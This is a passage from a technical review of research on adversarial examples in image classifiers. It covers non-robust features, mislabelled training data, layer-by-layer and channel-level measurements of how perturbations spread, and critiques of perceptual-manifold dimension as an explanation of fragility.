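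Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, and that fixing bugs in networks would therefore not remove the vulnerability. They also saw the failure to transfer as evidence that transfer depends on useful features. Both points are sound, but their argument that networks rely more on the non-robust features in fixed-shift data than on the visible ones holds less generally. It fits Ilyas and colleagues' result, 43.7% for the non-robust features against 16.2% for the visible ones, but in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment with ordinary PGD the visible features scored higher, 40.4% to 23.7%. Which features a network relies on more evidently depends on the attack used to make the data.

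### Other kinds of learning

Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features should count as features, arguing that a truly useful feature should help a network whatever its training task. They used supervised networks to make robust and non-robust datasets, then trained networks on these datasets in four ways. One was ordinary supervised training, and the other three used no labels: a contrastive method learned to match altered copies of the same image, a masked method filled in hidden patches, and a diffusion model removed added noise. Finally, they trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images.

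On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 in supervised learning but only 0.141 in the diffusion model, while the ratios for robust features were 0.880 and 0.861. Attacks likewise transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between networks trained on different tasks, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of learning.

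The results are consistent with the patterns being in the data and predicting labels. Learning a faint pattern hardly helps a network fill in a patch or remove noise, so training without labels does little to encourage it. Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that the patterns are useful for classification, and their evidence for that still holds. Li and colleagues' result shows that the training task helps determine which fragile patterns a network learns. The non-robust features they extracted from the three label-free methods did not transfer to other tasks either.

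### Sorting adversarial examples into two kinds

If some adversarial examples use features of the data and others exploit bugs, how common is each kind? Crawford and colleagues built a measure on the observation that Nakkiran's bugs do not transfer. It puts a number on their comparison of each attacked network with four identically trained ones. If F is the average of the four networks' class probabilities, x the original image and x′ the perturbed one, the score is

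score = JS( F(x), F(x′) ) / average JS between clean images of the two classes

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the other networks' answers as much as swapping the image for one of the target class. A score near zero means it barely changed their answers. Crawford and colleagues call such a perturbation an adversarial bug.

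The score agrees with two other signs of useful features. In the fixed-shift experiment, training on non-transferring perturbations gave 7.8% test accuracy, compared with 33.4% for PGD. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the network still gave the target label to 95.1% of PGD examples at 16/255, but to only 3.9% of the non-transferring examples. It gave 85.7% of the non-transferring examples their true label again.

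The next table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a score below 0.10. "Robust images" means standard training on a dataset made with an adversarially trained network.

| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | not given | not given |
| Standard, on robust images | not given | 40.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | not given | not given |
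| Adversarial | not given | not given | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |

For a standard network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget are bugs, and almost all at 8/255 use features shared with the other networks. Bugs evidently need smaller perturbations than features do. They may still exist at 8/255, because the attack runs for 100 steps and keeps strengthening the target class after the label has changed. An image that could have fooled the network through a bug at 1/255 may therefore end up full of useful features at 8/255. The kind of adversarial example a researcher finds thus depends partly on the budget.

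With adversarial training, both kinds first appear at larger perturbations. Crawford and colleagues found that the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that introduces features of another class averaged about 3.3/255 for a standard network and 13/255 for an adversarially trained one. The average for a network trained with SAM was the same as for the standard network, which explains why SAM reduced bugs without improving robustness to perturbations of 8/255.

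The measure also suggests why robust images give so little robustness. At 8/255, the network trained on them had almost no accuracy left, and over 90% of the successful attacks on it scored above 0.10. The network's main weakness was therefore non-robust features, which the robust images were supposed to exclude. Crawford and colleagues next used this network as the filter to make another dataset, and the resulting images looked like those made with an ordinary network. The researchers suggest that a robust feature can be made of many non-robust ones, and that a new network trained on the images can learn those parts separately. If so, a dataset cannot by itself force a network to use robust features.

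This argument assumes that transfer is a sign of useful features. The five networks share an architecture and a training method as well as their data, so a perturbation could transfer because the architecture produces the same weakness every time. Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds to lie on a continuum, and warn that the measure will not suit tasks where repeated training runs give very different networks.

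### Mislabelled training images

Wrong labels in the training data can also cause bugs. Nakkiran demonstrated this by flipping 10% of the labels on a set of images that were all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise. The pixel values were near −1 or +1, so a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly and withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single epoch, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

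Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that memorised errors have this effect on any classifier. The proof assumes that the images form clusters, each with a radius of at most ρ and a single true class. In a large enough training set, every cluster will almost certainly contain at least one mislabelled image. A classifier that fits all the training labels gets that image wrong, and since the image is within 2ρ of every other image in the cluster, it is an adversarial example for all of them. With ten equally common clusters and 1% of labels flipped, about 5,300 training images give a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled image.

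The bound is much weaker for photographs. They vary so much that it takes many clusters to make each one tight enough for 2ρ to be a small perturbation. With 10,000 clusters, the theorem requires about 12 million training images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Sanyal and colleagues accept that real networks are far more vulnerable than memorised errors alone would make them.

To show the effect in trained networks, they generated 4,000 images by adding random noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, flipped some of the labels, and trained until the networks made no training errors. For some amounts of label noise, test error stayed close to zero while error under PGD at 64/255 jumped. In the activations before the last layer, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images. As they randomised more labels on the full MNIST set, error under attack also rose much faster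 than clean error. Part of the rise may come from the attack working better, since wrong labels keep a network's outputs from becoming so confident that its gradients vanish, as ambiguous marks did for the ballot networks.

Real datasets contain wrong labels too. Sanyal and colleagues found several in MNIST and CIFAR-10 that standard networks fitted and adversarially trained ones did not. However, they found these labels by looking through the adversarially trained networks' training errors, so those networks were bound to have missed them all. A fairer test gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. A standard network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one missed 997, 994 of them randomised. Its errors were almost entirely confined to randomised labels, but about 8,000 of those labels must have been wrong, so it still memorised most of the wrong labels.

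Sanyal and colleagues argue that correcting every label would not make standard networks robust, because training also favours decision boundaries that are too simple. They reduced this problem by training on finer labels. CIFAR-100 has 100 narrow classes grouped into 20 broad ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the narrow classes, with its outputs summed into the broad ones, made fewer errors at every attack budget than one trained directly on the broad classes. This agrees with the feature-averaging theory, which predicts that finer labels improve robustness.

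### What the data cannot settle

These experiments rule out any explanation that mentions only the architecture or the optimiser, since networks that shared both differed greatly in fragility when the images or labels changed. They also establish that ordinary images contain predictive patterns that small perturbations can reverse, and that several architectures learn them. But Ilyas and colleagues made all their altered images with trained networks, so the images contain only patterns that those networks had already learned. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that not every network will necessarily learn a pattern present in the data, and that some patterns may be learnable only by certain architectures. Nobody has removed the fragile patterns from photographs without using a robust network, so the share of ordinary vulnerability that they cause remains unknown. Changing the data also does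 not show in which layers or directions of a network a small perturbation grows into a wrong answer.

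## Measurements by layer, channel and direction

To find where an attack takes effect in a network, researchers compare each layer's activations on a clean image and on its attacked copy. They also retrain, reset or swap parts of the network and check how its predictions change. Some studies place the failure in the first few layers and others in the last. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a disturbance can grow in one layer, change the predicted class in another, and be easiest to prevent in a third.

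### Growth of a perturbation from layer to layer

Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, followed perturbations through a network with the perturbation-to-signal ratio. If f_l(x) is the output of layer l for image x, and e is the perturbation, then

PSR_l = ‖f_l(x) − f_l(x + e)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

A ratio of 3% means that the attack has changed the layer's output by 3% of its length. If the ratio starts at 3% and each of ten layers multiplies it by 1.4, it ends at 3% × 1.4¹⁰, or about 87%. If each layer multiplies it by 1.1 instead, it ends at about 8%. A modest difference in every layer can therefore make one network fragile and another robust, even if no single layer stands out.

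On CIFAR-10, the ratio grew from layer to layer in a standard-trained network, while adversarial training limited its growth in a second network. The gap between the two networks widened quickly in the early layers and more slowly after that. Bakiskan and colleagues think early layers are important because perturbations that aren't dampened there keep growing through the later layers.

Snowballing alone does not make the early layers more important, though, because the layers' growth factors have the same product in any order. In the example, removing the growth from either the first or the tenth layer lowers the final ratio from 87% to 62%. Early layers matter more only if they amplify more than the others, as they seem to here, or if later layers cannot undo their effects.

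The ratio also ignores direction. A later layer may discard a large change, while a small change in the direction that decides the class may be enough to alter the prediction. The ratio can also rise when the perturbation has not grown. If the signal's length falls from 100 to 50 while the perturbation's length stays at 3, the ratio doubles from 3% to 6%. Comparing the perturbation with random noise of the same size would help, since growth that also occurs with noise can't explain why attacks succeed where noise fails.

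### Retraining part of a network

A more direct test is to retrain some of the layers and see whether the network becomes robust. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided VGG and ResNet classifiers, two common families of convolutional networks, into six modules each. They trained a whole network, either on clean images or adversarially. They then froze some modules, reset the others to random weights, and trained those by the other method. They attacked the resulting network with 200 steps of PGD.

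On CIFAR-10, the networks were robust only if the early modules had received adversarial training. Retraining the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy. Siddiqui and Breuel also adversarially retrained the first layers of a ResNet-18, varying how many they retrained. Retraining the first layer improved robustness the most, and the gains levelled off after seven layers. Trying every combination of modules showed the same pattern. They concluded that adversarial retraining of the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness.

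The early layers were less dominant in a ResNet-50 trained on the larger images of ImageNet, where the middle modules also mattered a great deal. Siddiqui and Breuel point out that most of this network's weights are in its later modules, and that the first modules may be too small to provide robustness on such a large dataset. The ImageNet training also used a one-step attack and half the perturbation budget (4/255), so the dataset was not the only difference.

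Bakiskan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 and moved the boundary between frozen and retrained parts one layer at a time. The table gives the average loss of their ResNet under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3.

| Frozen convolutional layers, counted from the input | Frozen part trained adversarially, rest on clean images | Frozen part trained on clean images, rest adversarially |
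|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 1.6 |
| First 5 of 17 | 19.8 | 1.8 |
| First 9 | 10.7 | 2.4 |
| First 13 | 6.8 | training failed |
| All 17 | 2.3 | training failed |

In the middle column, the first few adversarially trained layers reduce the loss the most, but accuracy under attack had not improved at all with about a quarter of the ResNet adversarially trained. Bakiskan and colleagues prefer to measure the loss because it avoids this floor effect.

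But the loss can also mislead, because it can fall without the predicted label changing. If a network is confidently wrong about an image, for example, halving all its logits roughly halves the loss. The robust early layers may therefore have made the network less confident in its wrong answers without making it much harder to fool.

The right-hand column counts against the claim that robust early layers are necessary. When the first five layers were trained on clean images and then frozen, adversarial training of the rest reduced the loss to 1.8, compared with 1.7 when the frozen layers had also been trained adversarially. Training failed only when many more layers trained on clean images were frozen. The VGG network failed with fewer such layers. With three, its loss under attack was 2.1, slightly better than the 2.3 of the fully adversarial comparison, but its loss on clean images rose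 from 0.66 to 1.17. With four, it did no better than guessing. Bakiskan and colleagues think that by then the perturbation has grown too large for the later layers to learn from their input.

The harm from ordinary early layers therefore depends on whether the later layers can adapt. Siddiqui and Breuel destroyed a network's robustness by retraining its first two modules on clean images while the later modules were frozen and could not compensate. In the right-hand column of the table, the later layers learned to work with ordinary early layers, and a few such layers did little harm to robustness.

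The two studies still differ somewhat, since Siddiqui and Breuel report that adversarially retraining only the late layers fails. Siddiqui and Breuel may have drawn the line between early and late layers further from the input. Batch normalisation could also contribute to the difference, because Bakiskan and colleagues let the stored averages of frozen layers keep updating. Attacked images shift those averages, and keeping them fixed would have hampered training. Bakiskan and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but the results change fairly smoothly from one boundary to the next, so chance probably didn't produce the overall pattern.

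### Correct classes in the middle layers

Fort's experiments seem to place the failure near the network's output instead. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports that attacks that changed the final answer of a ResNet152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 left its early and intermediate activations largely consistent with the original class. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) give the example of an attack that makes a network label a dog as a car, while the intermediate layers still contain mostly dog-like features. To read a class from a middle layer, researchers train a probe, a small linear classifier that takes that layer's activations as input.

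A small example shows how this can be true of a network whose early layers amplify the perturbation. Suppose a middle layer represents an image by two numbers. The first is evidence for "dog", and the probe reads only that one. The second is zero for most clean images. The later layers subtract twice the second number from the first to get the final score, and a positive score means "dog".

| | First number | Second number | Probe | Final score |
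|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 | 0 | 10, dog | 10, dog |
| Attacked image | 8 | 6 | 8, dog | −4, not dog |
| Attacked image, early layers pass on half the disturbance | 9 | 3 | 9, dog | 3, dog |

The perturbation-to-signal ratio in the middle layer is already 63%, yet the probe still gives the right class, and the label changes only at the end. Adversarial training of the early layers could prevent the error by halving the disturbance, and so could changing the later layers so that they don't use the second number. These observations are consistent, but they suggest different locations for the failure.

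The middle layers can thus be heavily disturbed and still retain the original class. The final layer applies the same weights to clean and attacked images, so its output can differ only if its input has changed. An attack on the network's output also isn't designed to fool a probe, which is not part of the network. In this respect a probe resembles a second classifier that shares the network's early layers, and Fort's result resembles an attack failing to transfer from the network to that classifier.

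*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* also reports that attacking one intermediate layer has limited effect on the classes that probes read from earlier and later layers. The result for later layers is more surprising, because all the information they receive has passed through the attacked layer or around it through a skip connection. It suggests that later layers rely on different directions in the attacked layer's activations from those the probe reads. A probe therefore measures what information is available in a layer, which may not be the information the network uses. It also doesn't show how well the layer would withstand an adaptive attack, the kind that broke Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence.

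### Clean and attacked activations compared

Siddiqui and Breuel compared whole patterns of activation, whereas probes measure one direction per class. They recorded the values of all of a layer's channels at many positions in each of 1,000 images. They then plotted these patterns with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a plane and keeps near neighbours together as far as possible.

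In a standard-trained ResNet-50, the patterns from clean and attacked ImageNet pictures already differed substantially after the first of the network's four main blocks and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the two sets were much closer and shared many peaks. Results were consistent with two other methods of drawing the points and on CIFAR-10.

Siddiqui and Breuel infer that attacks on undefended networks produce activation patterns that natural images do not, whereas attacks on robust networks turn one natural pattern into another. Ilyas and colleagues found that perturbations for standard networks contain patterns that also predict the labels of clean images. Both can be right if an attack adds familiar patterns at unusual strengths or in unusual combinations. Gorton and Lewis's sparse-autoencoder measurements fit this explanation, since PGD nearly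 tripled the number of active dictionary features in the last stage of a ResNet18.

The plots don't show how large the effect is, because t-SNE does not preserve distances between groups of points. Part of the overlap in the robust network may also arise because more attacks fail on it, and a failed attack usually changes the activations less than a successful one.

The drawings also don't show which part of the difference changes the label. In the two-number example, the attacked image has the pattern (8, 6), far from clean patterns such as (10, 0), but the probe still classifies it correctly. The early separation that Siddiqui and Breuel found is therefore compatible with the results from Fort's probes.

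### Inputs that a layer cannot tell apart

Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, judge a layer by the best classifier that anyone could build on its output. Let f be the first layers of a network, and let u and v be images from different classes. Their measure is the smallest budget that lets an attacker change both images until f gives the same output for each:

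ε_f(u, v) = the minimum of max(‖u − u′‖, ‖v − v′‖) over all u′ and v′ with f(u′) = f(v′)

When this happens, the two images collide. Any later computation must produce the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them. If f leaves images unchanged, the attacker must move both to the midpoint between them, so the measure equals half the distance between the images.

A pair of ReLUs can reduce how far an attacker must move each of two images to make their outputs match. Take u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5), which are about 12 apart. Without the ReLUs, each would have to move about 6 to meet halfway. With them, the attacker can change u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5), moving each image by only 5. Both come out as (4, 0) because a ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the attacker can leave the −5 unchanged.

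For a linear layer and an ℓ2 attacker, the measure is half the length of the part of u − v that the layer responds to. A layer with 300 outputs responds to at most 300 of the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. If the difference between two images were spread evenly over all 784, the layer would keep √(300/784), or about 62%, of the difference's length, and the attacker's budget would shrink to the same fraction.

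Bhagoji and colleagues searched for collisions between images in two-class versions of MNIST and FashionMNIST, and used them to calculate the lowest loss under attack that any classifier on top of a given layer could reach. In a standard-trained, fully connected network with three layers, the first linear layer raised this minimum, and the first ReLU raised it significantly further. The second linear layer added little, but the second ReLU raised it measurably. Narrower layers raised the minimum more. The first linear layer of a convolutional network did not raise it, because that layer has more outputs than inputs. The layers of adversarially trained networks generally raised the minimum less than those of standard-trained networks.

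The result for the first linear layer comes from an exact formula, but from the first ReLU on, it depends on a search that can miss the closest collision. Missing it makes a layer look better than it is. The harm from the first ReLU is therefore real and may be larger than measured, and the small effect measured for the second linear layer may also be an underestimate.

An attack can succeed without a collision if it fools the network's actual later layers, which may be far worse than the best possible ones. Bhagoji and colleagues report results for ℓ2 budgets between 2 and 6, but distortions with a length of only about 1.7 reduced one of Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST networks to zero accuracy.

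The measure also counts every injective layer as perfectly robust, a limitation that *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) aims to remove. An injective layer always gives different outputs for different inputs, so two images collide only when they have become identical, and the budget is still half the distance between them. The rationale is that later layers could undo any harm the layer does. The measure therefore attributes all vulnerability to layers that reduce the number of dimensions, which Gao and colleagues also identify as a source of vulnerability in their theory of feature compression.

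Convolutional networks usually have far more values in their intermediate layers than in their input. The first layer of a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10, for example, turns 3,072 values into 16,384. The original measure therefore cannot show how much such layers contribute. Wang and Cullina instead multiply the layer's output by a random matrix that projects it into fewer dimensions, and measure collisions there.

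Suppose an image consists of two numbers, a and b, and its class depends on a. Two images are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a layer outputs (0.1a, 10b). The layer is injective, so the original measure gives 1, the same as without the layer. Now suppose the projection happens to add the two outputs, giving 0.1a + 10b. The images project to 0.1 and −0.1, and changing b by about 0.01 in each makes them collide at zero. Without the layer, the projection would give a + b, and each image would need a change of about 0.71. The smaller change shows that the layer has shrunk the useful number and magnified the other one.

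Unlike a random projection, a trained layer can pick out the useful number. The next layer of the real network might respond only to *a*, in which case the poor scaling would do no harm. The projected measure shows how hard it is to build a robust classifier on a layer's output. To find out whether a particular network fails there, researchers have to look at what its later layers do.

### Swapping single channels

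Each channel of a convolutional layer applies its own small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the whole image. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested which channels carry an attack. They ran a clean image and its attacked copy through the first layer of an undefended network, replaced some channels of the clean output with the attacked versions, and ran the result through the rest of the network. They used only images that the network had classified correctly.

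In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, whose first layer has 16 channels, swapping the most damaging single channel lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. Swapping the worst set of three lowered it by 98 points, although most of the 560 possible sets had little effect. If the damage from single channels merely added up, three could lower accuracy by at most 57 points, so the later layers must combine the disturbances in a way that increases the total damage.

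Coppola and Lee had to swap more channels to do serious damage in other networks. In an EfficientNetV2 with 32 channels in its first layer, swapping some sets of four cut accuracy by more than 50 points on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In a small network that told handwritten 3s from 7s, serious damage began only when they swapped almost half of the 16 channels.

The number of channels that must be swapped before accuracy falls sharply depends on the attack as well as the network. The results above come from Auto-PGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack. Coppola and Lee also tried the white-box Carlini and Wagner attack and the black-box HopSkipJump attack. With either one, accuracy fell sharply only after they had swapped nearly all the channels. This is probably because both attacks produce small perturbations that only just change the label, so removing almost any part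 restores the original label. Auto-PGD continues past that point within its budget, so part of its perturbation can be enough to change the label.

The same sets of channels had the largest effect on the logits under all three attacks. This may be because later layers react strongly to any change in those channels. Swapping in activations from an image with random noise would test this. If the ranking stayed the same, these would be the channels that matter most to the network overall, rather than ones that are especially vulnerable to attacks.

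### Correlation, intervention and repair

Coppola and Lee also found that the damaging channels tended to have larger kernels, measured by the ℓ2 norm. They suggest that large weights enlarge the perturbation. The finding is a correlation across the channels of a few first layers, and the suggested mechanism is doubtful because, in a standard ResNet20, batch normalisation follows the first layer and divides each channel by its typical spread, which cancels the effect of a larger kernel.

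A more plausible cause is how strongly a channel responds to the attack relative to natural images. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values 0.50 and 0.51. A kernel that averages them outputs 0.505, and an attack at 8/255 can shift this by 0.031, or 6%. A kernel that subtracts one from the other outputs a difference of 0.01, and the same attack can shift this by 0.063, more than six times the signal. Normalisation would then magnify both the signal and the disturbance. Nobody has shown that the damaging channels in the ResNet20 work this way, but if they do, this could explain the harm from batch normalisation that Galloway and colleagues found.

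The swaps are stronger evidence than the correlation because Coppola and Lee changed the channels directly and kept everything else fixed. The swaps show that the disturbance in three channels is enough to fool the ResNet20, but not that it is necessary. Testing that would mean running the attacked image, restoring those three channels to their clean values, and checking whether the right label returns. If the disturbance in the other 13 channels could still fool the network, restoring the three would achieve little. Even if the right label returned, this would show only that this attack depended on those three channels, and an attacker who knew about the repair might find another way to fool the network.

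Resetting a layer to its starting weights is a cruder intervention, a form of ablation that removes what the layer learned in training. Siddiqui and Breuel found that resetting early layers of a standard-trained ResNet-50 tended to make it significantly more robust on CIFAR-10. They take this as a sign that training creates the susceptibility. But ablation can damage a network in ways that look like robustness. A network that labels every CIFAR-10 image "frog" has 10% accuracy that no attack can lower, while an ordinary network's accuracy under attack is close to zero. A gain in accuracy under attack is therefore convincing only if the altered network still classifies clean images well.

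Repair experiments test what would make a network robust. For example, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani's *First Line of Defense* redesigns only the first layer, using larger kernels, more channels and a step that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. They describe the result as an implicit filter against adversarial noise. If such a layer works, the beginning of a network is a good place to stop a perturbation, but the ordinary first layer may not have been at fault, since a filter could equally protect later layers that are too sensitive.

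*A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls a part of a network semirobust if that part is robust, and proves that the remaining layers are then robust too, provided each depends strongly enough on the semirobust part. The ResNet of Bakiskan and colleagues shows why such a condition is needed. Its first nine convolutional layers came from an adversarially trained network, but after the other layers were trained on clean data, its loss under attack was still 10.7. The later layers had evidently learned to respond to the small disturbances that the robust layers let through.

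## Comparisons across many trained networks

A measurement inside one network may reflect a peculiarity of that network. Comparing many networks can show whether a property generally correlates with fragility, and it can rule out a proposed cause if robust networks have as much of it as fragile ones. But it cannot establish a cause by itself, because the networks usually differ in several ways. For example, adversarially trained networks are much less confident than standard ones about images they classify correctly, so confidence will correlate with robust accuracy in any collection that contains both. Yet dividing all of a network's logits by ten lowers its confidence without changing any predicted label, so low confidence cannot be the reason those networks are robust.

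### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues compared networks by the *perceptual manifold* of each class, which is the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to that class:

{ x : every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and p(class | x) > 0.9 }

The set for "cat" can contain meaningless patterns as well as photographs of cats. To sample the set, the researchers started from random noise, with pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and followed the gradient until the image was in the set.

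They estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Three equal variances give a participation ratio of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate instead uses the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to the nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, this ratio exceeds μ for a share μ⁻ᵈ of samples, so it should exceed 1.1 for 83% of samples in two dimensions but only 15% in twenty. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so for the networks it is only a lower bound.

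| Undefended network | Values per image | Participation ratio, network | Two-neighbour estimate, network | Participation ratio, natural images | Two-neighbour estimate, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 to 11 | 21 to 23 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |
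| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured | about 20 | not measured |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.6 between the image and a text such as "a photo of a bedroom". This threshold is strict, since natural photographs typically reach about 0.3 and noise about 0.25. The set of images that met it had about the same dimension for a string of random letters as for the real descriptions, and all the samples looked like noise.

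Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and natural images exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They propose that this misalignment is the origin of adversarial examples, since a set that fills nearly all of image space lies close to every image.

### The ellipsoid argument

To put numbers on this idea, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the perceptual manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in a D-dimensional space. For a random image, they derived an expected squared distance of about

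(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term is the gap in directions where the ellipsoid has no thickness. The second is the distance by which the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other directions. When D is 3,072 and d is small, the squared distance is about 500, nearly the 512 that separates two random images.

Their simulation used half-axes between 6 and 30, which makes the full-dimensional ellipsoid about as large as the standard network's set. They report that the squared distance then falls to about 50. Their formula gives only 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and does not account for how far a random image sticks out beyond the short axes. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid gives about 52, so the simulation is right and the formula is inaccurate at full dimension.

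A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.7. The toy model shows that a region can get closer as its dimension rises, but the region is still too far away to explain adversarial examples.

The region's size matters as much as its dimension. A ball of radius 1 extends in all 3,072 dimensions, yet its expected squared distance from a random image is about 468. Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has full dimension, even in robust networks. A network's output changes continuously, so if its confidence exceeds 0.9 at one image, it also exceeds 0.9 at all sufficiently close images in every direction. The two estimates instead describe how evenly the samples spread out.

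### The correlation across 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues drew two predictions from their hypothesis: networks with higher-dimensional perceptual manifolds should have lower robust accuracy, and those manifolds should be closer to any given image. They tested both on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones. The squared distance from the starting noise to the finished sample rose from near zero to about 600. The trends were the same on ImageNet. They describe the correlations as clear but give no coefficients.

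Only one of the 18 networks had standard training. The other 17 had some form of adversarial training, which changes many properties of a network at once, so the correlation provides almost no evidence about why some undefended networks are more fragile than others. Even a defended network can have a high dimension and still be considerably robust. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios ranging from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the frog figure is barely below that of the standard network.

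An earlier study by Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, did compare networks without adversarial training and found the opposite trend. They started from a training image of another class and searched a random flat slice of image space for the target class. If the search usually succeeds only once the slice has d* dimensions, the class region has about 3,072 − d* dimensions. Similarly, in three dimensions, a random line usually meets a plane but misses another line.

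For a standard ResNet20, this method also gave more than 3,000 dimensions for every CIFAR-10 class. The dimension was higher in networks that were wider, trained on more images, or more robust to noisy or corrupted images. It was lower in networks trained on random labels. The better undefended networks had higher dimensions, whereas Salvatore and colleagues associate high dimension with fragility.

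The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues measured resistance to random corruption, not the smallest adversarial perturbations. Their method also ignores distance, so a small nearby region counts the same as a large distant one if both span the same directions. But the claim that dimension governs robustness needs to be tested across standard-trained networks, and the closest available evidence is against it.

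### The effect of the starting noise

The participation ratio of the standard network may mostly describe the noise from which the sampling started. For N samples of pure noise with D values each, the ratio is about

D / (1 + D/N)

With a million samples of 3,072 values each, pure noise would score 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the standard WideResNet. If the ImageNet estimate also used a million samples, pure noise would score about 131,000, close to the figure for the ResNet-50.

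Other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues fit this explanation. The variances of the standard network's samples cluster around 0.1 in every direction, close to the 0.083 variance of noise drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The samples also have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. A tiny change to the starting noise is enough to make a fragile network confidently classify it as a cat, so the finished image is still essentially that noise. With a robust network, the search has to move much further from the starting noise and overwrites it. A high participation ratio may therefore result from the short distance the search travels, in which case tests of the two predictions largely measure the same thing.

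Dimension and distance also need not vary together. Suppose a classifier labels an image "bright" when its average pixel value exceeds 0.7. An attack at 8/255 can shift that average by at most 0.031, so most images are hard to push across the boundary. Sampling raises all the noise pixels by about the same amount until the average reaches 0.7. The resulting images still look like noise and have a participation ratio of about 3,060, but their squared distance from the starting images is about 130. Recognising objects is a harder task, but the example shows that a classifier can be robust even when its perceptual manifold has very high dimension, so low dimension is not a general requirement for robustness.

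The confidence threshold is another possible source of bias. Standard networks often assign 95% confidence or more to the CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, while robust ones assign 60% to 70%. A threshold of 90% therefore selects ordinary predictions from a standard network but only unusually confident ones from a robust network, which could make the robust network's set look smaller and more distant. Setting each network's threshold at its own typical confidence would test this.

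The distance measurements are more informative than the dimension estimates. For the truck class, Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search starting from natural images, and the distances correlated strongly with those measured from noise. This supports the observation that, in fragile networks, photographs lie close to regions that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class. Attacks had already shown this, so the dimension estimates add little to the explanation.

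### Robust networks and human perception

Salvatore and colleagues take low dimension as a sign that a network's perception is closer to human perception. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples looked like a horse, a dog and a deer. These came from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Most samples from the other networks and classes looked like noise.

Robustness does not guarantee that a network's category boundaries match human ones. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each labeled differently by two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the pictures made to produce a disagreement between it and another classifier, each classifier predicted individual choices between 48.6%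 and 51.3% of the time. The majority of other participants predicted them at least 85% of the time.

The average is near chance by design, because each person's choice must match exactly one of two disagreeing classifiers. Reznik and colleagues have better evidence from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Because every network was defended, the experiment shows that robust networks still fall well short of human agreement, but not how much adversarial training improves alignment.

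### Transfer to handcrafted features

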